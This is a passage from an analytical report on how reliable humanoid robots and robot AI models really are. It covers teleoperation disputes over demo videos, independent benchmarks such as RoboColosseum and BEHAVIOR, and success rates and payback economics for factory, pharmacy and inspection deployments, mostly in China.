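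Tesla has had several disputes of this kind. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers spotted signs of an operator just out of shot. Musk said in a follow-up post that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. Other makers, including the Chinese company Astribot, then began to put "no teleoperation" on their videos, according to Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit*. That October, people behind the scenes helped Optimus robots mingle with guests at a Tesla event, according to The Verge's *The Optimus robots at Tesla's Cybercab event were humans in disguise* (2024).

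In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot handing out water in Miami lifted its hands to its face as it fell backwards, like a person taking off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that the fall had raised doubts about the robots' autonomy. The gesture suggests that a person was controlling the robot remotely, but a robot trained on recordings of teleoperation might have copied it.

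Musk has since made the same accusation against others. According to IT之家, he said in July 2026 that the viral humanoid demonstrations were all scripted or remotely controlled, and that Optimus would be the first robot capable of general tasks. He was promoting a competing product, but he was partly right. Chinese government media acknowledged in October that remote control was still a common way to get humanoids through complex tasks.

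The dispute over NEO, a home robot from 1X, was about how to interpret scenes in a video that aren't labelled as autonomous. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, an operator in another room controlled it with a headset. The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X's launch video labelled two scenes (opening a door and putting away dishes) as autonomous. The company's chief executive replied that everything labelled as AI was fully autonomous. That may be accurate, but many viewers would have assumed that the unlabelled scenes were autonomous too.

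Makers often release videos without saying whether the robot was autonomous. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and AgiBot had labelled one in part. Five, from Unitree, UBTech and Boston Dynamics, came with no information about autonomy, and the NEO video had no captions to check.

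One of the unlabelled videos was the launch video for Unitree's H2-X, the robot that fought off an attacker. Unitree had labelled a different video "Fully Autonomous" in September, so the missing label makes it somewhat more likely that an operator or a script controlled the H2-X, though the omission could also be an oversight. Token Runner couldn't establish who or what controlled the robot.

Viewers are bad at judging from a video whether a robot is teleoperated or what it can do. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries, including China. Without labels, people correctly judged whether a robot was teleoperated 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 65% of the teleoperated videos but only 45% of the others, so many of them probably tended to assume teleoperation. Only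 28% correctly identified which tasks a robot could do, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

People sometimes dispute whether the footage is real. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, examined a widely shared, AI-generated clip of Chinese "robot soldiers". Viewers have also doubted footage of real robots. EngineAI released behind-the-scenes footage of its T800 in December 2025 after viewers suspected that its kicks were computer-generated, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm shares video to counter claims* (2025).

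UBTech had a similar argument with Brett Adcock, the head of its rival Figure, who said that reflections in a video of marching Walker S2 robots looked inconsistent. UBTech answered with an uncut sequence and a drone shot with the original sound, The Express Tribune reported. Adcock was still unconvinced, according to *‘It is fake’* in VnExpress. Uncut footage is good evidence that the robots exist and can march together, but it shows little about how well they would work in a factory.

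### What live events and everyday use can show

Live events are better evidence than videos because the organisers announce the attempt before anyone knows the result, whereas an advertisement would leave out a fall or a collision. In November 2025, XPeng cut open the leg of its Iron humanoid to prove that it was a machine. Two months later, Iron fell in a shopping centre, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Demo vs Reality Tracker (2026)* (2026). The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) lists an XPeng robot's fall on stage in Shenzhen, probably the same fall, and a robot belonging to another company or owner that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu.

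A race with published rules tests durability as well as speed. A robot that runs a half marathon in two-metre steps takes about 10,500 of them. If it finishes without falling and the steps are roughly independent, the rule of three puts its fall rate on that kind of road below about one in 3,500 steps. Rules can also specify whether the robot or a person is in control. According to Xie, 23 of the 30 sports events at the 2026 Games required full autonomy.

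Judging reliability by the winner alone has the same problem as choosing the best take, because with 100 teams at least one is likely to do unusually well by chance. The share of all entrants that finish is a better guide.

A long unedited stream lets anyone count the failures. A robot that handles a parcel every 20 seconds makes 1,440 attempts in eight hours. If it succeeds about nine times in ten, those attempts are enough to measure its success rate at that job to within two percentage points. But the camera has to show the whole work area, because otherwise staff could clear a jam or replace the robot off camera.

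Buyers can find out whether a robot is worth its price. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) describes a customer in Beijing who tried a cleaning service that used a robot. The robot organised shoes, folded clothes and changed rubbish bags, but a human cleaner came with it, and the customer found it rather inefficient and too big for a small home.

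A sale is weaker evidence than such an account. Chan reports that many of China's humanoid orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises and that some were for entertainment. Repeat orders from private companies that had used the robots for a year would be much better evidence of the robots' value.

Demonstrations can also show that sceptics were wrong. Benjie Holson, whose list of household tasks appeared in the previous section, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one. Holson had published his tasks beforehand, so the company couldn't design its demonstration around something its robots already did well.

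### Ranking the evidence

The table is ordered from the weakest evidence of reliability to the strongest. The order would differ for other questions. For example, a race is the best test of running speed.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited clip without labels | The robot can make these movements, if the footage is genuine | Who was in control, real speed, number of takes |
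| Uncut clip at normal speed, with control stated | One complete success | Success rate |
| Live performance announced beforehand | Success without a second take | Performance without rehearsal or on another stage |
| Race with published rules and full results | Speed, endurance, share of robots that finish | Other kinds of work |
| Long unedited stream | Failures and interventions per hour at one job | Performance at other sites |
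| Maker's own test with a stated number of attempts | Success rate in the stated conditions | Whether the maker chose easy conditions |
| Outsiders' test with unfamiliar tasks and rooms | Success rate in new situations | Wear, repairs and cost |
| Buyers' records over many months | Reliability and cost in real use | Whether other buyers would get the same results |

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure is large-scale testing in real environments. His example was pouring wine from any bottle into any glass.

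### What makers should disclose

Nakajima proposes, as a minimum standard, a line of text in the corner of the video or at the start of its description stating whether the video contains computer-generated images or teleoperation. In the experiment, such labels raised the share of correct answers about teleoperation by only 2.9 percentage points, even though they contained the answer. They also slightly reduced overestimates of what the robots could do, but the effect was no longer detectable once people watched videos without labels.

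Labels will therefore do little for people scrolling past, but they are still worth having because journalists, investors and buyers can hold a company to a written statement. A label can be false, so someone outside the company should be able to check the original recording.

For judging reliability, Nakajima's minimum leaves out the most important number, which is how many attempts the company made. A fuller disclosure would cover:

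- who or what controlled the robot's balance, route and choice of actions
- the playback speed and any cuts
- the number of attempts and successes, and what counted as success
- whether the robot had trained with these objects or in this room, and what staff had mapped or arranged beforehand
- every intervention, reset and repair
- the hardware and software versions, and whether customers can buy them.

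Robot makers should define success before they start a demonstration. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then put the cup on a table and tipped it over. Of the three researchers watching, two called this a failure and one called it a success.

Some companies already publish part of this information. Figure tested a model in 30 homes that were new to it, used the same version for each task in every home, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It reported a 56% success rate, according to Token Runner. Figure measured this itself, but the result is more useful to a buyer than a flawless video.

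A good caption could be short: "This video is a single shot at normal speed. The robot chose its own actions and had not seen these objects before. It succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts, and staff stepped in during the other four." If the attempts were independent, a viewer could infer that the robot's true success rate in those conditions was probably between 81% and 97%.

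## How do the robots' AI models score in independent tests?

In independent trials on physical robots, today's AI models usually fail at tasks they have not trained for. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in places such as offices, homes and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Without training on the tasks, no model succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task in the test room, the best models succeeded about 80% to 95% of the time on robot arms. On Unitree's G1, the only humanoid in the study, every attempt failed.

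### Unfamiliar tasks

The trials ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. In each one, an operator made up a task using the objects at hand, wrote an instruction, and ran two models one after the other on the same robot, with everything in the same starting position. The operator didn't know which models they were. Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

Operators also rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. The models completed 31% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10.

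Five of the models were specialised vision-language-action models. The other three (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) were general AI models that controlled the robot through a software interface. In 901 direct comparisons between a general and a specialised model, the general model got further in 394, the specialised model got further in 265, and the rest were ties. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better on average than the specialised models they were compared with, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

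MolmoAct2, from the Allen Institute for AI in the US, was the best specialised model in every category. Several of the people behind the tests had also helped to build it. The operators didn't know which model they were watching, so they could not easily favour it. But for two of the robots, all the specialised models had trained on data compiled by MolmoAct2's developers, which may have suited MolmoAct2 best. A Singaporean robotics grant funded the study.

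### Tasks with 100 demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the five specialised models on 20 tasks, five for each type of robot. People teleoperated the robots to record 100 demonstrations per task, and each model made 25 attempts. The SO-101 is a cheap single arm, the Franka is a research arm and the YAM system has two arms.

| Model | Developer | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
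|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence (US) | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Nvidia (US) | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| G0.5 | Galaxea (China) | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | Robbyant (China) | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

Two of the YAM scores are low partly because operators stopped the tests early to prevent damage. They ended LingBot's drawer task after one attempt and GR00T's microwave task after nine, and counted the remaining attempts as failures.

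The two Chinese models have the lowest averages across the three types of arm, although G0.5 came second on the YAM. This is weak evidence about Chinese robot AI as a whole, because the test did not include AgiBot's GO-3, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 or Galbot's models. It also used an older American model, π0.5 from 2025, which Physical Intelligence has since followed with π0.7.

The G1 had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. It failed all 625 attempts across the five models, and on average completed 13% to 23% of the steps that operators checked. People had completed all five tasks by teleoperating a G1 to record the demonstrations, so the robot's body was capable of the work and the failures came mainly from the AI models. Most of the models had been trained largely on data from robot arms, and 100 demonstrations may be too few for them to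 learn how to use a humanoid.

A good score on one robot or task did not reliably predict a good score on another. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five specialised models at unfamiliar tasks but first after the demonstrations. LingBot opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but got the marker into its holder 22 times.

### What makes a comparison fair

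Blinding matters because operators often have to judge whether an attempt succeeded. When MolmoAct2 had to close a laptop, it got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Its score could be anywhere from 28% to 96% depending on how strict the operator was, so an operator who knew which model was running could change the result without meaning to.

Researchers at seven universities had already made 612 blinded pairwise comparisons on one type of robot arm in *RoboArena* (2025). Their ranking, which combined results from many sites, came closer than a ranking from one fixed site to the result of a much more exhaustive test. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence was one of the researchers, so these testers too were not entirely separate from the developers.

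If operators choose their own tasks, one model may get easier tasks than another. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 12% chance of completing one that is two units harder. If both models in a pair fail a task, its estimated difficulty goes up, and neither model's ability estimate drops as much as it would for failing an easy task.

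With 25 attempts per task, a model that succeeds 13 times could have a true success rate from about 34% to 70%. Averaging over five tasks narrows the range, but GR00T's lead over π0.5 on the SO-101 (82% versus 78%) is still too small to show which model is better.

Ranking the models takes far more data. About 1,100 of the blinded comparisons were enough to put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the full results, but reaching 95% took about 4,750. Nguyen and colleagues also split the sites randomly into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. The two rankings matched on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the YAM but only 59% for the SO-101. Chance alone would give 50%.

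Other organisers keep conditions fixed so that a test can be repeated exactly. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardises the lighting, the layout and the way operators reset objects for 18 physical tasks on three types of robot. A non-profit foundation runs its leaderboard without commercial funding. *RoboDojo* also includes 42 simulated tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra ranks above 40 publicly available models, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

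In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe another large testing programme on physical robots. Most of them work for Dexmal, a Chinese company that develops robot models and so has a commercial interest in how such models rank. The others work for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and helped to found *RoboColosseum*.

### A hundred household tasks in simulation

Researchers can test longer tasks in simulation. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), which Stanford University researchers organise, teams control a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro, a Chinese robot with two arms on a wheeled base. The robot must do 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated homes. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of each task, and each run can last up to 1.5 times the average human time.

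The ranking uses a "Q-score", which gives partial credit for each part of the goal that the robot achieves. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, list the official results, which come from 20 hidden versions of each task:

| Team | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
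| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The 2025 winner fully completed only 12.4% of runs, although that year's contest had half as many tasks and allowed more time for each. A fourfold improvement in a year is very fast, even if some of it came from better preparation for this contest.

Chinese teams did well. IF1001 comes from the Shenzhen company Intellifusion, and Anyverse and Autolab are connected to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists The North Star as a Huawei team in 2025, and it probably still is. An independent team won in 2025, and Nvidia, whose software the simulator is built on, came second.

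Some scores are lower on the hidden versions. The Anyverse team's paper reports that its system completed 45.4% of runs on the public versions, but its official score on the hidden ones was 32.0%. The team may have entered a different system from the one in the paper, but teams can also unintentionally fit their systems to the public versions. He and colleagues scored about the same in their own tests (40.9%) as in the official one (41.2%). They also calculated that counting only their best run for each version of each task would have given them 79.5%.

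The organisers had enough computing power to retest only the top few entries. They did not retest the entry that came ninth, so its score of 27.3% is the team's own figure (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*).

General AI models also did well on these tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Larchenko and colleagues let it practise 14 tasks that their own model was bad at, and its average Q-score on them was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for their model. But GPT-6 Astra took about 17 times as long as the simulated events did, and the simulation paused whenever the model was computing, which would not happen in a real kitchen.

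### When the room or the objects change

On BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task, the model that Larchenko and colleagues entered in 2025 had a Q-score of 0.757, and their 2026 model scored zero. In seven of the ten public versions of the task, the bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. The lower position probably explains part of the drop, but not all of it, because the robot also failed in the other three versions.

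Practising a task in one room layout only partly helped GPT-6 Astra do it in others. It succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts in layouts it hadn't seen.

The *RoboColosseum* results fit this pattern. π0.5 completed 94% of its attempts on the two-armed YAM with demonstrations from the same room. When both the task and the room were new, no model exceeded 13% in any category. Some of the gap is because the tasks were harder, so it does not measure the effect of the room alone.

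Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only its notes and code. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with deliberately different rooms, lighting and details.

### Contests with referees

Contests also test robots independently, although the results are usually points rather than success rates. In the household event at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, Galbot's robot beat 15 other teams, working autonomously and scoring close to full marks. According to a Chinese government media article that reads much like an advertisement for Galbot, the organisers then made teams repeat their robots' skills to rule out cheating, allowing up to five tries, and Galbot's robot passed on its first.

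The same article reports that most teams in the work events chose teleoperation even though it halved their scores, presumably because they expected their robots to earn less than half as many points without a person in control.

In 2026, 48 teams took part in a contest at ICRA, a major robotics conference. It began in simulation and ended with industrial tasks on physical robots: turning metal parts to the right angle, moving bottles, and scanning and sorting parcels. A Chinese team led by Fang Bin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, was the only one to get full marks in a physical task, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026).

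### China's national standards

In August 2026, Yu (2026), in *China's humanoid boom hits its next bottleneck*, named making robots measurable as one of the industry's next problems. The Chinese government had started on this in the spring. On 28 February, a committee of the industry ministry released the country's first national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI, which more than 120 research institutes, companies and users had helped to write. According to CGTN, it has six parts:

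- basic standards common to the whole field
- "brain-like" and intelligent computing, which includes training data and how developers train and install models
- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications, meaning how companies develop, operate and maintain robots in particular settings
- safety and ethics, over a robot's whole life.

CGTN gives no minimum endurance, success rate or safety level for any of the six. Those numbers would normally come in the individual standards, because a standard system is mainly a plan for which standards to write. The framework does provide for measures of task success in each setting, but without pass marks a robot can't pass or fail them. A useful pass mark would specify the task, the conditions and the number of attempts, for example 95% success over 300 attempts in rooms the maker has never seen.

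Common standards could help even before anyone agrees on pass marks. If every company had to count interventions the same way, buyers could compare two robots without running their own tests.

### What nobody has tested yet

None of these tests covers months of unattended work. BEHAVIOR runs average at most about nine minutes, and the longest event at the Games took half an hour. In *RoboColosseum*, operators put the objects back after every attempt, so a robot never had to deal with a mess left by an earlier mistake. Worn gears, dirty cameras and the cost of repairs don't affect the scores.

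Harm to people and property also gets little attention. Nguyen and colleagues count a dangerous attempt as a failure, the same as a harmless one in which the robot never touches the object. Five-fingered hands are largely missing from these tests, because the G1 in their study and the robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge both have two-finger grippers.

The 3,000-hour endurance test described in the previous section would be expensive but possible, because Nguyen and colleagues have promised academic groups 10,000 hours of free testing.

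## How well do the robots do in paid work?

Most humanoids in Chinese factories do one simple job at one workstation, and they are often slower than a person. A few have worked faster than a person at a single repetitive task. Many of these jobs are still trials, and most of the figures come from the companies that make the robots.

### UBTech's Walker robots

In January 2026, UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that the company's Walker S2 humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. A person also had to change the robot's hands when it switched tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

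UBTech is aiming for 80% by 2027. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks that might be enough for a factory, because robots need no breaks or holidays. If the percentages refer to output per hour, a robot at 80% needs ten hours to do what a person does in eight, and a robot at 50% needs 16. At 30% it needs almost 27 hours, so it can't match one worker's shift even by running 24 hours a day.

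According to SigmaLive, a staff member at the Liuzhou training centre gave a lower figure for the humanoids there, 20% of a person's speed or output at simple tasks. Those robots are still learning, so the figure probably understates what they could do at a job after months of practice.

Geely, a Chinese carmaker, began testing UBTech's humanoids in 2025 at the Ningbo factory of its Zeekr brand, where they sorted materials, moved boxes and handled components. But Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". The humanoids may have been useful for learning what such robots can do.

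UBTech's best-known foreign customers are also still testing its robots. Airbus bought a Walker S2 and called the collaboration "a very early concept testing phase". The American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought some for its semiconductor plants. MERICS's *UBTech* describes both arrangements as pilots or concept tests. Marco Wang, a researcher at the market research firm Interact Analysis, told the Financial Times that most humanoid deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centres and provided little evidence about commercial use.

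In the first half of 2026, UBTech tested ways for its robots to do several factory jobs, including loading machines and stacking goods on pallets. The technologies it used included teleoperation, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026*. A factory that needs an operator for each robot saves little labour, so a buyer would want to know which of these jobs the robots did autonomously.

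On 29 November 2026, UBTech launched a successor, the Walker S3, which has more onboard computing power and runs for up to eight hours, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). UBTech says quick-detach arms and hands, along with other changes, cut repair time by 76%. Faster repairs would help a factory a lot, but the launch report from the Chinese news site The Paper, *优必选发布新一代人形机器人* (2026), gives no figure for the S3's output relative to a person, which is needed to tell whether UBTech is on course for 80%.

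### Xiaomi's nuts and panels

Xiaomi tests its humanoids in its own electric-car factory in Beijing, so it is both supplier and customer. In the first trial, two robots took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them on a fixture for tightening, according to Assembly Magazine (2026). They worked for three hours and completed about 90% of their tasks. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reported in March that Xiaomi called the trial an internship.

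The production line has a 76-second cycle, so it runs about 142 cycles in three hours. If the robots attempted one pair of nuts per cycle, a 90% success rate would mean about 14 failures, or one every 13 minutes.

By July, the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That is a large improvement in four months, but at the same pace the robots would still fail seven or eight times in an eight-hour shift, compared with about four times for workers.

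Xiaomi's July announcement left out the cycle time, the share of time the robots were running, their level of autonomy and the number of parts they handled, as humanoid.guide pointed out in *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*. Parolari (2026) noted in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the 98% success rate applied to one task and that people still had to intervene.

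Xiaomi's robots had also started two other jobs, folding parts bins and sorting soft side panels for the centre console, and succeeded 90% of the time at each. In November, Xiaomi announced the first full eight-hour shift, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). Two humanoids took the panels out of bins and slid them into narrow slots in a rack. When a panel jammed, the robot pulled it back a little, adjusted its wrist and tried again. When one robot ran low on battery, it went to charge and the other took over. A small wheeled robot picked up dropped parts.

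*人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026), an admiring article from the Chinese technology news outlet QbitAI, reports that the safety operator never had to step in. It doesn't give the number of panels or the success rate. The robots may still have failed on the first try at one panel in ten, as in July, but become better at recovering. For a factory, recovery may be just as good, as long as the retries don't hold up the line.

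The article also says Xiaomi's video of the shift plays at 10 to 100 times normal speed, which makes it hard to see how a robot handled any one panel. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) raised doubts about how autonomous the robots in the video were. Even if they were fully autonomous, one shift without an intervention is compatible with an average of one intervention every 2 hours and 40 minutes, by the rule of three explained earlier.

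### Jobs where a robot keeps up

Some robots are faster than the people they replace. On a production line for car safety equipment, a worker took about 18 seconds to tap a hole in an aluminium seat-belt part, and a robot called the G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). At its fastest, the robot produced about 40% more parts per hour than the worker.

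In a trial at a large electronics manufacturer, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That is one every 12.6 seconds, and if the attempts were independent, the robot's true error rate was probably below about one in 760. (Xinhua names the maker as PIABOT Robotics, but the robot's name and the eight-hour trial match AgiBot's G2 at Longcheer, so this is probably the same machine.)

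This is much stronger evidence of reliability than Xiaomi's video because it includes a count. But the company supplied the figures, and Xinhua doesn't say whether staff refilled trays or adjusted the robot during the day. The job was also probably easier than Xiaomi's, since rigid electronic parts keep their shape, unlike soft panels.

Garment factories need robots that can handle fabric, which is even softer. Aitu, a sewing-technology company in Zhejiang province, is testing robots that separate two pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing. Aitu says the robots separate the pieces in 97% of attempts, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. If those rates are independent, about 95% of attempts end in an acceptable garment part.

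The 97% figure covers one type of product and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu and said the robots could do individual steps well but could not run a whole production process without people. Three Chinese clothing manufacturers are trying the robots. Lou said factories cannot recruit or keep enough workers, so a robot slower than a person may still be better than leaving a workstation empty.

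### Pharmacies and shops

Galbot has put robots into pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, where they collect medicines for delivery orders. Each robot uses its cameras to find the product on the shelf and picks it up with a gripper or a suction cup. A typical pharmacy stocks 5,000 to 6,000 products in 30 to 50 square metres, according to Galbot's chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli.

The robot takes about a minute per item, and Galbot says it succeeds more than 95% of the time. At those rates, a robot working without a pause would attempt about 60 items an hour and fail on up to three of them. With a 95% success rate, it would complete a three-item order without a failure about 86% of the time (0.95³).

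The effect of these failures depends on whether someone is nearby to fix them. If a pharmacist can fix each one in two minutes, three failures an hour take up six minutes, which leaves most of the saving. At night, when nobody is in the shop, each failure could delay an order until morning. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift at full pace, the robot would need a success rate of 99.8%.

Most of the failures happen because the robot can't grasp an item, not because it picks the wrong product. In a pharmacy, a missing medicine is much less dangerous than a wrong one. Galbot said it had not timed its robots against people, but it believes they could match or exceed a person's total output by working continuously, even if a person is faster at each item.

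Zerith, a start-up in Hefei, sells a wheeled robot for 199,000 yuan. By April 2026, its robots were in an airport and in supermarkets in two cities. Three pilot shops with robots opened in Shanghai in March, and the best took more than 20,000 yuan in a week during the May Day holiday, according to *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom, Part II* (Lucia, 2026). Many customers may have come to see the robot, and the best shop's holiday takings don't show whether it can cover its rent in an ordinary week.

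Xiaomi is also testing a wheeled robot in the shared rooms of a staff apartment block. In a 32-minute video shot in a single take, it completed more than 50 small chores in three rooms, including sweeping crumbs off a table, collecting cups and straightening cushions. It checked each room for anything it had missed before leaving. The video is good evidence that the robot could clean those rooms at least once. Xiaomi had collected several hundred hours of training data, some of it by teleoperating the robot on site, so the video is only weak evidence that the robot could clean other homes.

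### Robot dogs on inspection rounds

The most established job for quadrupeds is inspecting electrical substations, tunnels and industrial plants. Deep Robotics, which makes quadruped and wheeled robots for industry, sold only four humanoids in 2024 and 2025 combined but made a net profit of $4.2 million in 2025. Subsidies accounted for about 42% of that profit, so the company would probably have made a small profit without them.

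Inspection suits the robots because they rarely have to touch anything, so they avoid the gripping problems that make factory work difficult. A robot dog can also be slower than a person without holding up a production line. If a photograph is blurred, the robot can take another. Inspection routes are usually far easier than the English woodland where a Go2 got stuck or fell every 25 metres.

The hardest part of an inspection is often deciding whether a picture shows a fault. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 readings, one of which shows a real fault, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. Staff would get about ten false alarms. They can dismiss most of these in seconds from the photographs, but they can't fix a fault that the software missed. A utility comparing robot dogs therefore needs to know what share of real faults each one finds, as well as how often someone has to rescue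 it.

State Grid plans to buy humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs, and expects each machine to save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour, SigmaLive reports. That is about 500,000 to 800,000 yuan, or six to ten times a typical factory wage of 80,000 yuan, so each robot would have to do the work of several people or replace much more expensive specialists. A robot might do this by making several rounds a day at remote sites, but the estimate looks optimistic. The robots also keep people away from dangerous equipment, which is worth paying for even if the labour savings are smaller.

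### Humanoids in foreign workplaces

The longest humanoid deployments with published figures may be American. A Figure 02 humanoid worked for 1,250 hours over about ten months at a BMW car factory, according to Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026). If a single robot did all the work, it averaged a little under six hours per weekday. Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a site run by the logistics company GXO.

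These totals show that the robots lasted for months, which an eight-hour trial can't show. They are less informative about reliability. If Digit had needed help with 1% of its boxes, people would have stepped in about 1,000 times, and the total would be the same.

Figure's newer model, Figure 03, began sorting car parts into order at BMW around the end of June 2026, about two weeks before Xiaomi announced similar work. Tesla was further behind in January, when Elon Musk said its Optimus robots were not yet doing useful work in factories, according to 辛 (2026) in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*. Chan (2026) reported in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that humanoid start-ups in the United States and Japan are also struggling to find industrial buyers.

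The companies publish different figures, so buyers can compare few of these jobs directly. A dash in the table means there is no clear figure.

| Robot and job | Scale | Speed | Success rate | Help from people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker S2, boxes and quality control | — | 30–50% of a worker's output | — | Changing its hands | The Irish Times |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts (March) | 2 robots, 3 hours | 76-second cycle | 90% | — | TechRepublic, QbitAI |
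| Xiaomi, loading nuts (July) | — | — | 98% | Still needed | TechNode, Parolari |
| Xiaomi, sorting panels (November) | 2 robots, 8 hours | — | — | None | QbitAI |
| G2, electronics | 1 robot, 8 hours | 12.6 seconds per task | 2,283 out of 2,283 | — | Xinhua |
| Aitu, separating fabric | Trials at 3 manufacturers | — | 97% | Rest of the production flow | Xinhua |
| Galbot, collecting medicines | More than 24 cities | About a minute per item | Above 95% | — | SigmaLive |
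| Figure 02, car factory | 1,250 hours | — | — | — | Techstrong |
| Digit, warehouse | More than 100,000 boxes | — | — | — | Techstrong |

### Does a robot pay for itself?

Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculates that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. It assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and has to pay for itself in two years, according to MERICS. More generally,

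highest price = years to pay back × yearly wage × relative output × number of shifts

A robot with half a worker's output, on one shift, is worth 2 × 80,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 80,000 yuan over two years. A second shift raises this to 160,000 yuan. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The table shows the highest price at which a robot would pay for itself in two years, and how long a 300,000-yuan robot would take to do so.

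| Output relative to a worker | Highest price, one shift | Highest price, two shifts | Payback for a 300,000-yuan robot, two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48,000 yuan | 96,000 yuan | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 80,000 yuan | 160,000 yuan | 3.8 years |
| 80% | 128,000 yuan | 256,000 yuan | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 160,000 yuan | 320,000 yuan | 1.9 years |

Even if UBTech reaches 80% in 2027, a robot working two shifts would not quite be worth 300,000 yuan, and one working three would be worth up to 384,000. UBTech's own robots cost more than that. It earned 590.3 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or about 640,000 yuan each, including services.

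None of these figures includes supervision or maintenance. A robot with half a worker's output saves 40,000 yuan a year for each daily shift it works. Paying one person 80,000 yuan a year to watch two such robots cancels out the whole saving. If that person can watch ten, supervision costs 8,000 yuan per robot.

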